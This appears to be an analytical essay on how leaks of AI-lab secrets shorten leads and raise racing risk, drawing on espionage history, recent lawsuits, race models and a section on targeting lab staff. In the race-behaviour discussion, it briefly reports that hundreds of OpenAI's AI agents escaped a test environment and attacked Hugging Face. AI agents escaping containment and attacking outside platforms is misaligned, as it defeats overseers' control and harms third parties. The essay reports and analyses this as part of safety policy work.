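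DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning well before September 2024, or it may have learned something from the outputs of other companies' models. In either case, the four months don't measure how long a lab needs when it knows only that a reasoning model is possible, but they do show that a competitor can follow quickly without any known theft of files.

### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Historians have studied the effect of stolen secrets most closely in the case of the Soviet atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, began passing information to the Soviet Union while working on the British bomb project. From 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. In June 1945, a month before the first American test, he gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its main dimensions. The hardest part of the design was implosion, in which explosives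 arranged around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until a chain reaction starts.

The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of an American one. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), gives the common estimate of one to two years. If that is right, the Soviet programme, which took four years after the war, would have taken five or six without espionage.

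The Soviet physicists' own design offers a rough check on these figures. It was lighter and more powerful than the American one, but Soviet leaders wanted to test the copy first because they knew it would work. The physicists tested their own bomb in 1951, two years after the copy. They might have finished it sooner if they hadn't been busy copying, but they may also have learned things from the copy that made their own design easier.

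The main reason to doubt that Fuchs saved so much time is that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. It had to find and mine the ore and build a reactor to make enough plutonium for a bomb, and that reactor started up only in June 1948. If Soviet designers could have finished a working design of their own by the time they had the plutonium, getting one early saved them little. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, later recalled that about 100 tons of uranium found in Germany at the end of the war had saved about a year, which is as much as the lower estimate for all the spying combined.

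The way Soviet leaders used the information also limited its value. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the programme for Stalin, suspected it might be disinformation. He showed it to only a few scientists and used it largely to check the work of the others, who often had to redo the calculations. This helped them avoid some dead ends but saved less time than giving them the whole file would have.

Estimates also differ because they measure different things. The congressional figure covers espionage as a whole, not only what Fuchs passed on. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, also told the Soviets about implosion, so they would have learned something about it without Fuchs. In August 1945, the United States itself published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the bomb. The people best placed to judge also often had a stake in the answer. After the Soviet Union collapsed,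 former intelligence officers claimed much of the credit for the Soviet bomb, and physicists who had worked on it objected.

A leaked AI secret saves a rival lab time only if it speeds up the slowest part of the lab's work. That part may be getting enough chips, just as the Soviet programme was held up by a shortage of plutonium. Knowing the American design did not help the Soviets mine the uranium they needed to make plutonium, but a more efficient training method reduces the number of chips a lab needs. An algorithmic secret could therefore save proportionally more time than Fuchs did. However, many AI companies are working on the same problems and often publish what they find, so a secret method may not stay secret for long, and learning it early is likely to save less time.

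### What Linwei Ding gained

In the Ding case, the prosecution and defense argued in court about how much the AI secrets Ding stole were worth to him. He took more than 2,000 pages of files, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

In her closing speech, a prosecutor said expert witnesses had testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that Google had spent more than ten years developing. Ding's lawyer replied that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) also reports the defence's point that over 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue. That is more relevant to how well Google protected the documents than to their value to a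 competitor, which would not have had the same access.

Ding's lawyer made a better argument about value at the start of the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that she compared the files to one piece of a complex puzzle and said their value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into infrastructure. She added that much of the technology was already in published patents. The jury still found that Ding had stolen trade secrets, so it accepted that the secrets had some economic value. But both sides could be right about the time saved, because the files might spare a large company years of design work and do very little for a start-up that couldn't pay for that infrastructure.

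Ding's company, Zhisuan, seems to have been a start-up of that kind. It developed a software platform to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Mint reported that his lawyers told the court before his sentencing that the company was defunct. There is no public sign that it built a supercomputer, let alone a frontier model.

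The files may have helped Ding raise money. The prosecutor told the jury Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for technical detail. When the US State Department put sanctions on Zhisuan in October 2026, it said the start-up programme MiraclePlus had given the company seed capital in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in it. The department also said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets (Business Standard, *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). Because of the "or", that statement doesn't establish that the company gained anything from the files.

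The partial acquittal in August 2026 concerned Ding's intentions, not the value of the files. The judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had at most formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In late 2023, Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal.

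Ding's sentence doesn't help to measure the gain either. He has to pay about $189,000 in restitution, but restitution compensates a victim for losses, which can be very different from what the thief gained. The case shows that a person can take a great many secrets without getting much use out of them, but we can learn little from it about what a well-funded company or a state laboratory could have done with the same pages.

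### What the xAI case left undecided

OpenAI had the chips and engineers that Ding lacked, so it could have acted quickly on any useful secrets it received from a competitor. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, alleging that some of them had taken confidential information, including source code for xAI's chatbot, Grok.

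Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* quotes her as saying that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the former xAI employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI. The amended complaint concentrated on one engineer, Xuechen Li, and on a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. In June the judge dismissed that version for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported her holding that asking a candidate about past work is routine in hiring and doesn't amount to encouraging theft. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported that she also found xAI had not shown that Li disclosed its secrets in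 the presentation.

These rulings are evidence against xAI's allegations about OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about whether Li took anything. xAI's separate suit against Li and an FBI investigation were still under way when the judge ended the case against OpenAI, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

The law also requires more proof than a risk estimate does. In some American states, a company can argue that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use its secrets. California rejects that argument, as Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains, and a company suing there must show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret. A rival could therefore gain several months from what a new employee remembers without anyone being able to prove it.

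xAI's next problem would have been proving that its information was used. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article from the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, raises the question of how a company could show that a particular stolen file or method had shaped any part of a frontier model. If a rival's training costs fall to a third after it hires someone, the new employee may have brought the method that cut costs, or the rival's own researchers may have found it, and an outsider usually can't tell which. The lack of gains proven in court is therefore only slight evidence that rivals rarely gain from leaked secrets.

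### Copying a model from its outputs

A rival lab may be able to catch up without an insider by using distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. If those answers include the reasoning steps, the new model can learn from them too. DeepSeek openly used distillation on its own model, R1. Smaller models trained on R1's answers became better at reasoning without going through the same expensive process.

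Companies also distill competitors' models without permission. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, issued a warning about distillation, and Anthropic published a report on it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter because it competes with companies that copy its models.

DeepSeek shows how far a follower can get by means that are legal or, at worst, disputed. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests, with about a tenth of the computing power and money. They attribute this at least partly to better methods, including distillation from reasoning models. The tenfold saving may be overstated, because DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, not the research and experiments before it. Analysts put the company's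 total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Some of the saving would also have come with time anyway, because newer models benefit from what the field has learned since the older ones.

A leak can reveal things that distillation cannot, such as how a lab trained a model cheaply, which experiments failed or what the lab will release next. Distillation only copies what a model can do, and the rival needs access to the model first. A rival that relies entirely on distillation will find it hard to get ahead of the company it copies, because it always has to wait for the next model. A leaked training method could help it overtake that company, especially if the rival has more chips. A leak can also come from a lab that has not released the model or has restricted it to a few customers.

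However, a lab can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, limiting the number of questions or hiding the model's reasoning, while it can't undo a leak once a rival has learned the method. If labs get better at preventing distillation, leaks will probably become more valuable, because rivals will have fewer other ways to catch up.

### Leaks when followers are four months behind

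In May 2026, Epoch estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. This is an average over many skills, so the gap on any one skill, such as hacking, may be longer or shorter.

At fifteenfold yearly growth, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 in four months, so a threefold gain that worked in full would more than close the gap. If the leading labs had several such methods that nobody else knew, open models would probably be much further behind, especially since the leading labs also tend to have more chips. The short gap therefore suggests that the secrets followers lack are worth a few months in total rather than a few years, at least after the followers' own discoveries have offset some of them.

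This inference has two problems. First, followers may be keeping up by distillation, in which case the gap could be short even if the leaders' methods are very valuable. Second, Epoch can compare only models it can test. A lab may have a much better model in training, and a rival would most like to know the methods behind that model.

The time a leak saves therefore depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose that open developers will match any new model four months after its release. If an insider leaks the model's method on release day, the leak saves them at most four months. If the insider leaks it six months before release, it could save them up to ten. The formula sets a separate limit, which is about five months for a threefold gain at fifteenfold growth, and the real saving can't exceed the smaller of the two. For a method already in a public model, the limit is usually the time rivals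 need to catch up by other means. For a method still far from release, the size of the gain and the rival's ability to use it are more likely to limit the saving.

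## How a smaller lead changes the care that labs take

If a leak saves the nearest rival three months, the leading lab loses about three months of its lead. That alone doesn't make any AI system more dangerous. On the structural argument, the danger comes from how the labs respond, and the argument needs four premises:

1. A leak shortens the leading lab's lead.
2. A shorter lead makes caution more costly.
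3. Labs respond by taking less care.
4. Less care raises the chance of a disaster.

### Where the argument could fail

A leak shortens the lead only if it helps a lab that is close behind the leader. If the fifth-placed lab learns a secret and moves up to fourth, the lead stays the same. A leak can also increase the lead, as when an engineer at the second-placed lab tells a friend at the leading lab about a good method.

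The second premise depends on how much a lab loses by coming second. Suppose a safety test takes a month. A lab six months ahead can run the test and still release first, but a lab three weeks ahead can't. If second place is nearly as profitable as first, both labs lose little by running the test. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. But a lab that overestimates the benefits will still act on its estimate.

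There are precedents for and against the third premise, which is about behaviour. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 MAX under pressure to catch up with Airbus. But OpenAI slowed down despite fierce competition after hundreds of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It paused reinforcement learning training and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A serious enough incident can evidently outweigh a lab's wish to stay ahead, at least for a while.

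A smaller lead can be dangerous even if not every lab cuts corners. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to abandon safety may be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If two careful labs keep their standards while their lead over a reckless one shrinks, the reckless one is more likely to build it first.

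The fourth premise depends on what a lab would have learned in the time it gives up. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a leak that shortened the leading lab's lead by three months could do much more damage to safety today than it would have in 2023.

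### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this argument. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

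The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of building a working AI and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. This means that a team with enmity 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

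Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. They do this for three cases, in which teams don't know any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or all teams know every team's capability.

The last case is the easiest to work out for two teams. Let d be the leader's lead in capability, s its safety level and e the enmity. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − d. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be just under s − d. If it accepts second place, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. So the follower has no reason to overtake as long as

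(1 − e)s ≥ s − d

This simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1:

safety = min(1, lead / enmity)

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the top team. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches the same result as a special case of a more general model.

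### Cutting a six-month lead to three

The model measures a lead in the same units as safety, so a lead of 1 equals the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Suppose, for illustration, that dropping all precautions would save a lab ten months. A six-month lead is then 0.6, and a leak that saves the follower three months cuts it to 0.3. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

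| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (six months) | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 (three months) | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.1 (one month) | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With enmity 1, the leak raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 per cent. With enmity 0.5, the chance rises from zero to 40 per cent. The leader then ends up with a safety level of 0.6, and the follower could overtake only by going below 0.3. Overtaking would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to the follower, while second place is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so the follower has nothing to gain by cutting safety further.

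At an enmity of 0.25, the same leak does no harm. Less hostile rivals can lose more of their lead before they become careless, but each month they lose after that raises the risk more.

The bottom row is hard to believe, because it has two equally capable labs taking no precautions at all, even if they hardly mind losing to each other. This happens because the tiniest advantage decides the race in the model, so each lab always gains by being slightly less careful than the other.

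Emery-Xu and colleagues model the race as partly a matter of luck. They call the importance of performance "decisiveness". At a decisiveness of 1, a team whose net performance is 0.3 ahead wins about 57 per cent of the time. At 6, it wins about 86 per cent of the time. When luck matters a lot, giving up safety improves a team's odds only slightly, so teams are less willing to do it. The jump from 40 to 70 per cent is therefore an extreme case, and I would not read it as a forecast. But even in this more realistic model, close rivals who know they are close still take more risks.

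### Handing over a method and revealing a position

A leak can reduce a lab's actual lead over a rival, reveal to the rival where the lab stands, or do both. A leaked training method reduces the lead by making the rival more capable. A leaked test result or release schedule reveals where the lab stands, but may not make the rival more capable.

The race models treat these effects very differently. A leak of capability changes the lead in the formula above. A leak about standing moves the labs from one state of information to another. Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the average risk in each state, where chance decides how capable each team is, anywhere from 0 up to a fixed maximum. When the maximum is high, differences in skill tend to matter more than cutting corners. These are the averages that the formulas give for two teams:

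| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Every row of the table shows the least danger when teams know nothing about anyone's progress, including their own. A team that doesn't know how it compares with the others can't tell whether sacrificing a little safety would win the race. This isn't much use as advice, because labs already know a good deal about their own work.

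The more relevant comparison is between the last two columns. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the most risks. But a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which seldom happens when capabilities vary widely. If everybody knows everything, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often. Openness is therefore more dangerous in the first two rows, where capabilities vary widely. In the last row they vary less, so a weak winner is more likely, and openness is safer because some of these weak teams learn that their rival is no threat.

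Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisiveness matters here too. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, openness reduces the danger when decisiveness is below about 6 and increases it when decisiveness is higher. A lab deciding whether to reveal its progress would therefore need to know how much the outcome of the race still depends on luck, which seems very hard to measure.

A leak might also change decisiveness by showing that a method works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that as the uncertainty shrank, the American government spent far more on speed and relatively less on safety. A leaked result that showed a speculative approach to AI works could have a similar effect on several labs at once, even if their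 relative positions stayed the same.

These models leave out the most common kind of leak, in which one lab learns about another without the other knowing. A follower that discovers it is only a month behind may start skipping tests, while the leader continues as before because it believes it is six months ahead. The formula doesn't apply until the leader finds out.

### What rivals did with news of each other

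Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with several historical races, including the one to launch the first satellite. The United States knew about the Soviet programme but underestimated it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave priority to the delayed American satellite project. A test failed in December, and a launch succeeded in January 1958. The United States hurried once it learned that it was behind, as the model predicts for a close race.

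The missile race of the same period shows how false information can drive a build-up. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a dangerous build-up might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shared its true position.

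I doubt the truth would have been enough. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built nearly all of them after learning that it was well ahead. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a similar case. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose. By then the project had other reasons to continue.

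These cases are illustrations chosen to fit a model, and none isolates the effect of information. Still, they suggest that alarming news changes plans more readily than reassuring news.

AI labs may be especially sensitive to such news because they find it hard to judge how they compare with their rivals. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If so, a lab's idea of its lead rests partly on rumour, and a single leaked test score, even a misleading one, could change it a lot.

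### Assumptions behind the results

The formula depends on several assumptions that could easily be false for AI labs. One is that safety costs speed at a fixed rate, but some safety work also improves the product, as when a lab trains a model to follow instructions more reliably. Another is that there is one race with one prize. A lab that expects to release a new model every few months, and to compete again after losing, has less reason to risk everything on the next model.

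In the basic model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of an accident, but a lab that is behind can also cause one while testing its system. Emery-Xu and colleagues include this possibility and find that it makes the race more dangerous. This is because each lab bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, and the likely loser, which tends to be less careful, adds to the risk.

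A leak may also bring in a competitor that would otherwise have stayed out. Under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the average risk is 42 per cent with two teams and 53 per cent with three, when every team's capability is public, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2. The third team raises the risk because it makes the top two teams more likely to be close in capability.

The models also leave out regulators and agreements between labs, and they assume that nobody considers a disaster worse than losing to the most hated rival. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop the last assumption. In their model, two states each choose to pause work on superintelligence or to race, and racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The harm to a state from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning.

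When the states are nearly equal and don't fear catastrophe enough, both race. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. In an intermediate case, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. A leak that closes the gap could therefore make a leading state race when it would otherwise have paused. It would make less difference if both states greatly feared catastrophe. The 15 per cent figure is the weakest part of this analysis because it comes from surveys in which experts disagreed widely, but the general pattern doesn't depend on the exact number.

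### How people behave when they fall behind

At least one experiment has tested whether real people behave as the race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a game in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. After the first five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

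The hypotheses the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had chosen it, and that players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead.

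The finding about falling behind, which the paper's title emphasises, is the less certain of the two. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead tended to play more safely, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates don't show that a larger lead made them more careful. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

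The volunteers responded more strongly and more consistently to an opponent's behaviour. If labs react in the same way, a leak showing that a rival has skipped its safety tests could do more harm than one showing that the rival has a better model. An experiment with volunteers playing for small stakes is weak evidence about companies, but the race models would have given no reason to look for this effect.

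### Leads in the decisions of AI companies

Anthropic has explicitly tied its caution to its lead over competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

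This is better evidence for the structural argument than any of the models, because a frontier lab changed a written policy in the way the argument predicts. If a leak wiped out a significant lead, the company could stop meeting its own condition for pausing. But a policy only describes what a company says it will do. Anthropic might pause anyway after a frightening incident, as OpenAI did, or find a reason to continue despite a large lead.

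Amodei's September essay proposes ways to make slowing down less of a disadvantage. He asks frontier companies to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed the call to slow down. But Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that American courts could treat such an agreement between companies as a conspiracy to restrict output. As long as that risk remains, a lab that wants to slow down may have to do so alone, which would make its lead matter more.

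Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead of China while it slows down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on chip exports, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. Keeping secrets is thus part of his plan for letting US developers be more cautious. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a tension in this approach. It uses the model of Roussel and colleagues to argue that a laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, rather than when it has fewer chips. That is a fair point about the laggard, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a wider lead makes the race safer because the leader can take more precautions.

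Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company has more power to raise the standards of others, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If so, the company has been willing to give up some of its lead to be more careful. thezvi is less impressed, and writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, and at other times doesn't.

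Amodei has a stake in this. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that his proposals would protect established companies from newer ones. That is a reason to be wary of his account of Anthropic's motives, but less of a reason to doubt that a lab's lead affects its decisions, since a company that wants protection from competitors presumably cares a great deal about staying ahead of them.

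### When a smaller gap or better knowledge lowers the risk

Knowledge of a rival's position could also deter a government from racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even by bombing data centres. If every state knows this, they argue, none has much reason to try to dominate. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

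This works only if states can see roughly how far their rivals have got, and leaks are one way to find out. A leak about standing could therefore make a secret bid for dominance harder. But a false or exaggerated leak could provoke an attack, and Lambert's doubts about measuring the frontier apply to governments too. The argument is also not a reason to welcome leaks of capability, which would help more states make such a bid.

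In a different model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed* by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, whether a larger lead is safer depends on how hostile the rivals are. A laggard facing a moderately hostile rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a leak that helped it catch up would increase the danger. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the model gives a higher risk when the gap between very hostile rivals is wider. Presumably a state that is desperate and far behind will gamble on a technology it doesn't yet know how to make safe, so a leak that helped it catch up could reduce the risk.

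This contradicts Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which a wider gap never makes things worse. The models seem to differ mainly in who takes the dangerous step. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader always wins when all capabilities are public, so only the leader's precautions matter. If a laggard can also deploy a dangerous system, its desperation matters too. Which model fits better probably depends on the rivals. Two companies competing for customers look more like the moderate case than two governments that each fear domination by the other.

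Even where sharing knowledge would help, a leak is a poor way to do it. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. If an insider has already leaked those discoveries, the leader has less to offer in exchange for that agreement, because the laggard has them without having promised anything.

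A leak could also help if the lab that receives it is more careful than the one that loses it. Suppose a careful lab would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it finished first, and a careless lab a 50 per cent chance. If the careful lab has only a one-in-five chance of winning, the overall risk is 42 per cent. A leak that evens the odds cuts it to 30 per cent, provided that both labs behave as before. But if the closer race makes each lab skip enough tests to add 12 percentage points to its risk, the overall risk returns to 42 per cent. An insider who leaks to a lab they trust is therefore betting that it will keep its standards despite the extra competition.

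## How leaked details help states attack lab staff

An intelligence service could use a leaked list of who works on which project to decide whose email account to break into, and the break-in could expose the lab's technical secrets. In the race models, leaks reveal something about AI, such as a training method or how far another lab has got. A staff list contains nothing of that kind, so a rival's engineers could do little with it.

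This is a form of the misuse route with an extra step, because the state must still attack a member of staff to get anything valuable. The leak makes a difference only if the state would have done worse using only what anyone can find online.

### What an attacker can do with ordinary details

Amodei said in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million were a few lines of code, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. He was asking for more government help against spies, so he had a reason to pick a striking figure. Still, if a secret is that short, an attacker's main difficulty may be finding out who knows it. Job titles don't help much, since hundreds of people at a lab may be research engineers, but an internal chart of teams or a message thanking a colleague for solving a particular problem could narrow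 the search to a few names.

An attacker who knows which software a lab uses can concentrate on flaws in that software, and one who knows the lab's suppliers may find an easier way in. Suppliers can greatly increase the number of people with some kind of access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic later wrote that a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. The job would not have come with access to model weights, but it would have given a spy a plausible reason to be on the platform. To apply, the spy would have needed to know which vendors the lab used.

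Internal messages also help attackers by showing how people at the lab write to one another. Attackers can use this for spear-phishing, which means sending a deceptive message, written for one particular person, to obtain access or information. The message is more convincing if it mentions the right project, seems to come from the right colleague and concerns something the recipient was expecting. AI has probably made such messages easier to write. Anthropic (2026) studied misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026 and concluded that attackers with AI can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. AI could also make a stolen archive of messages more useful, since attackers wouldn't have to read it all themselves. But they can also use AI to search public sources about a lab's staff, which reduces their need for a leak.

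An attacker who knows about an employee's debts or grievances may not need to deceive them. Someone who owes money might accept a payment, and someone who feels cheated out of a promotion might enjoy talking to a sympathetic stranger. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it warned investors that outsiders could pressure its employees into sharing sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that this happens. There seems to be no public case of a state recruiting an AI lab's employee through a debt or a grudge. But outsiders can rarely look up employees' debts and grievances, so a state might learn more from a personnel department's leak than from a leaked staff list.

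### Twenty attempts to reach twenty people

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, of whom 20 hold a valuable secret. An attacker can make only 20 attempts, each against a different person, and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting into that person's account.

If the attacker knows the 20 names, every attempt targets someone who holds the secret. Each attempt fails with probability 0.95, so all 20 fail with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of getting into at least one account.

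If the attacker doesn't know the names and picks people at random, only one target in a hundred holds the secret. Each attempt then has a chance of 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, of getting into a useful account. The general formula is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − hp)^n

Here h is the share of targets who hold the secret, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and n is the number of attempts. With h at 0.01, p at 0.05 and n at 20, the attacker has about a 1 per cent chance of getting the secret. To raise that to 64 per cent without the names of the people who hold it, the attacker would have to try all 2,000 employees. That is a hundred times as much work, and somebody at the lab would be far more likely to notice.

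A real attacker would seldom start with no information, because researchers put their names on papers, speak at conferences and describe their jobs online. The next table shows how much the leaked names add if the attacker already knows roughly where to look.

| What the attacker knows | Share of targets who hold the secret | Chance of reaching at least one holder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1% |
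| The right department, of 200 people | 10% | 10% |
| The right team, of 40 people | 50% | 40% |
| All 20 names | 100% | 64% |

If public sources identify only the department, the leaked names raise the chance from 10 to 64 per cent. If public sources identify the team, the names raise it from 40 to 64 per cent, which is still a meaningful gain but much smaller than the comparison with random choice suggests.

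Leaked details can also make each attempt more convincing. If a stolen archive of messages doubled the success rate to 10 per cent, an attacker with all the names would have an 88 per cent chance of getting into a useful account. If better account protection cut the rate to 0.5 per cent, the same attacker would have only about a one in ten chance.

The formula also suggests that telling fewer people gives a lab only limited protection. If the lab cuts the number of holders from 20 to 5, the chance for an attacker who chooses at random falls from 1 per cent to about a quarter of 1 per cent. But an attacker who has the names can try each of the five people four times, instead of 20 people once each. Repeated attempts on one person probably work less well than attempts on new people, so the lab still gains something, but it gains much more if it also keeps the holders' names secret.

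### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is that attackers can move from one account to another. Someone who picks 20 employees at random has a 64 per cent chance of getting into at least one account, though probably not a useful one. If each break-in had a 50 per cent chance of eventually leading to someone who holds the secret, the attacker's overall chance of reaching such a person would be about 40 per cent, not 1 per cent. So a leaked list of names matters most at a lab with strong internal barriers, where an intruder can't easily get from the wrong account to the right one.

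The formula is also only accurate if the attempts are independent, and the same defence may stop all of them. If one email filter decides whether all 20 messages arrive, the attacker's chance of success is closer to the 5 per cent of a single attempt. Similarly, if an employee reports the fifth message and the lab blocks the rest, an attacker with all the names has a 23 per cent chance.

An attacker who gets into an employee's account may still not get the secret, because the employee may never have written it down or the attacker may not recognise it among thousands of files. The 5 per cent is invented, like the other numbers. The success rate might begin much lower, and an attack might still be worth trying for a state that can make thousands of attempts over several years.

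The 2020 attack on Twitter shows how internal details can help an attacker move from one employee to another. Not all of the employees the hackers first deceived had access to the tools that control users' accounts. Twitter later said that the hackers used those employees' logins to learn about its internal processes, then targeted colleagues who did have access.

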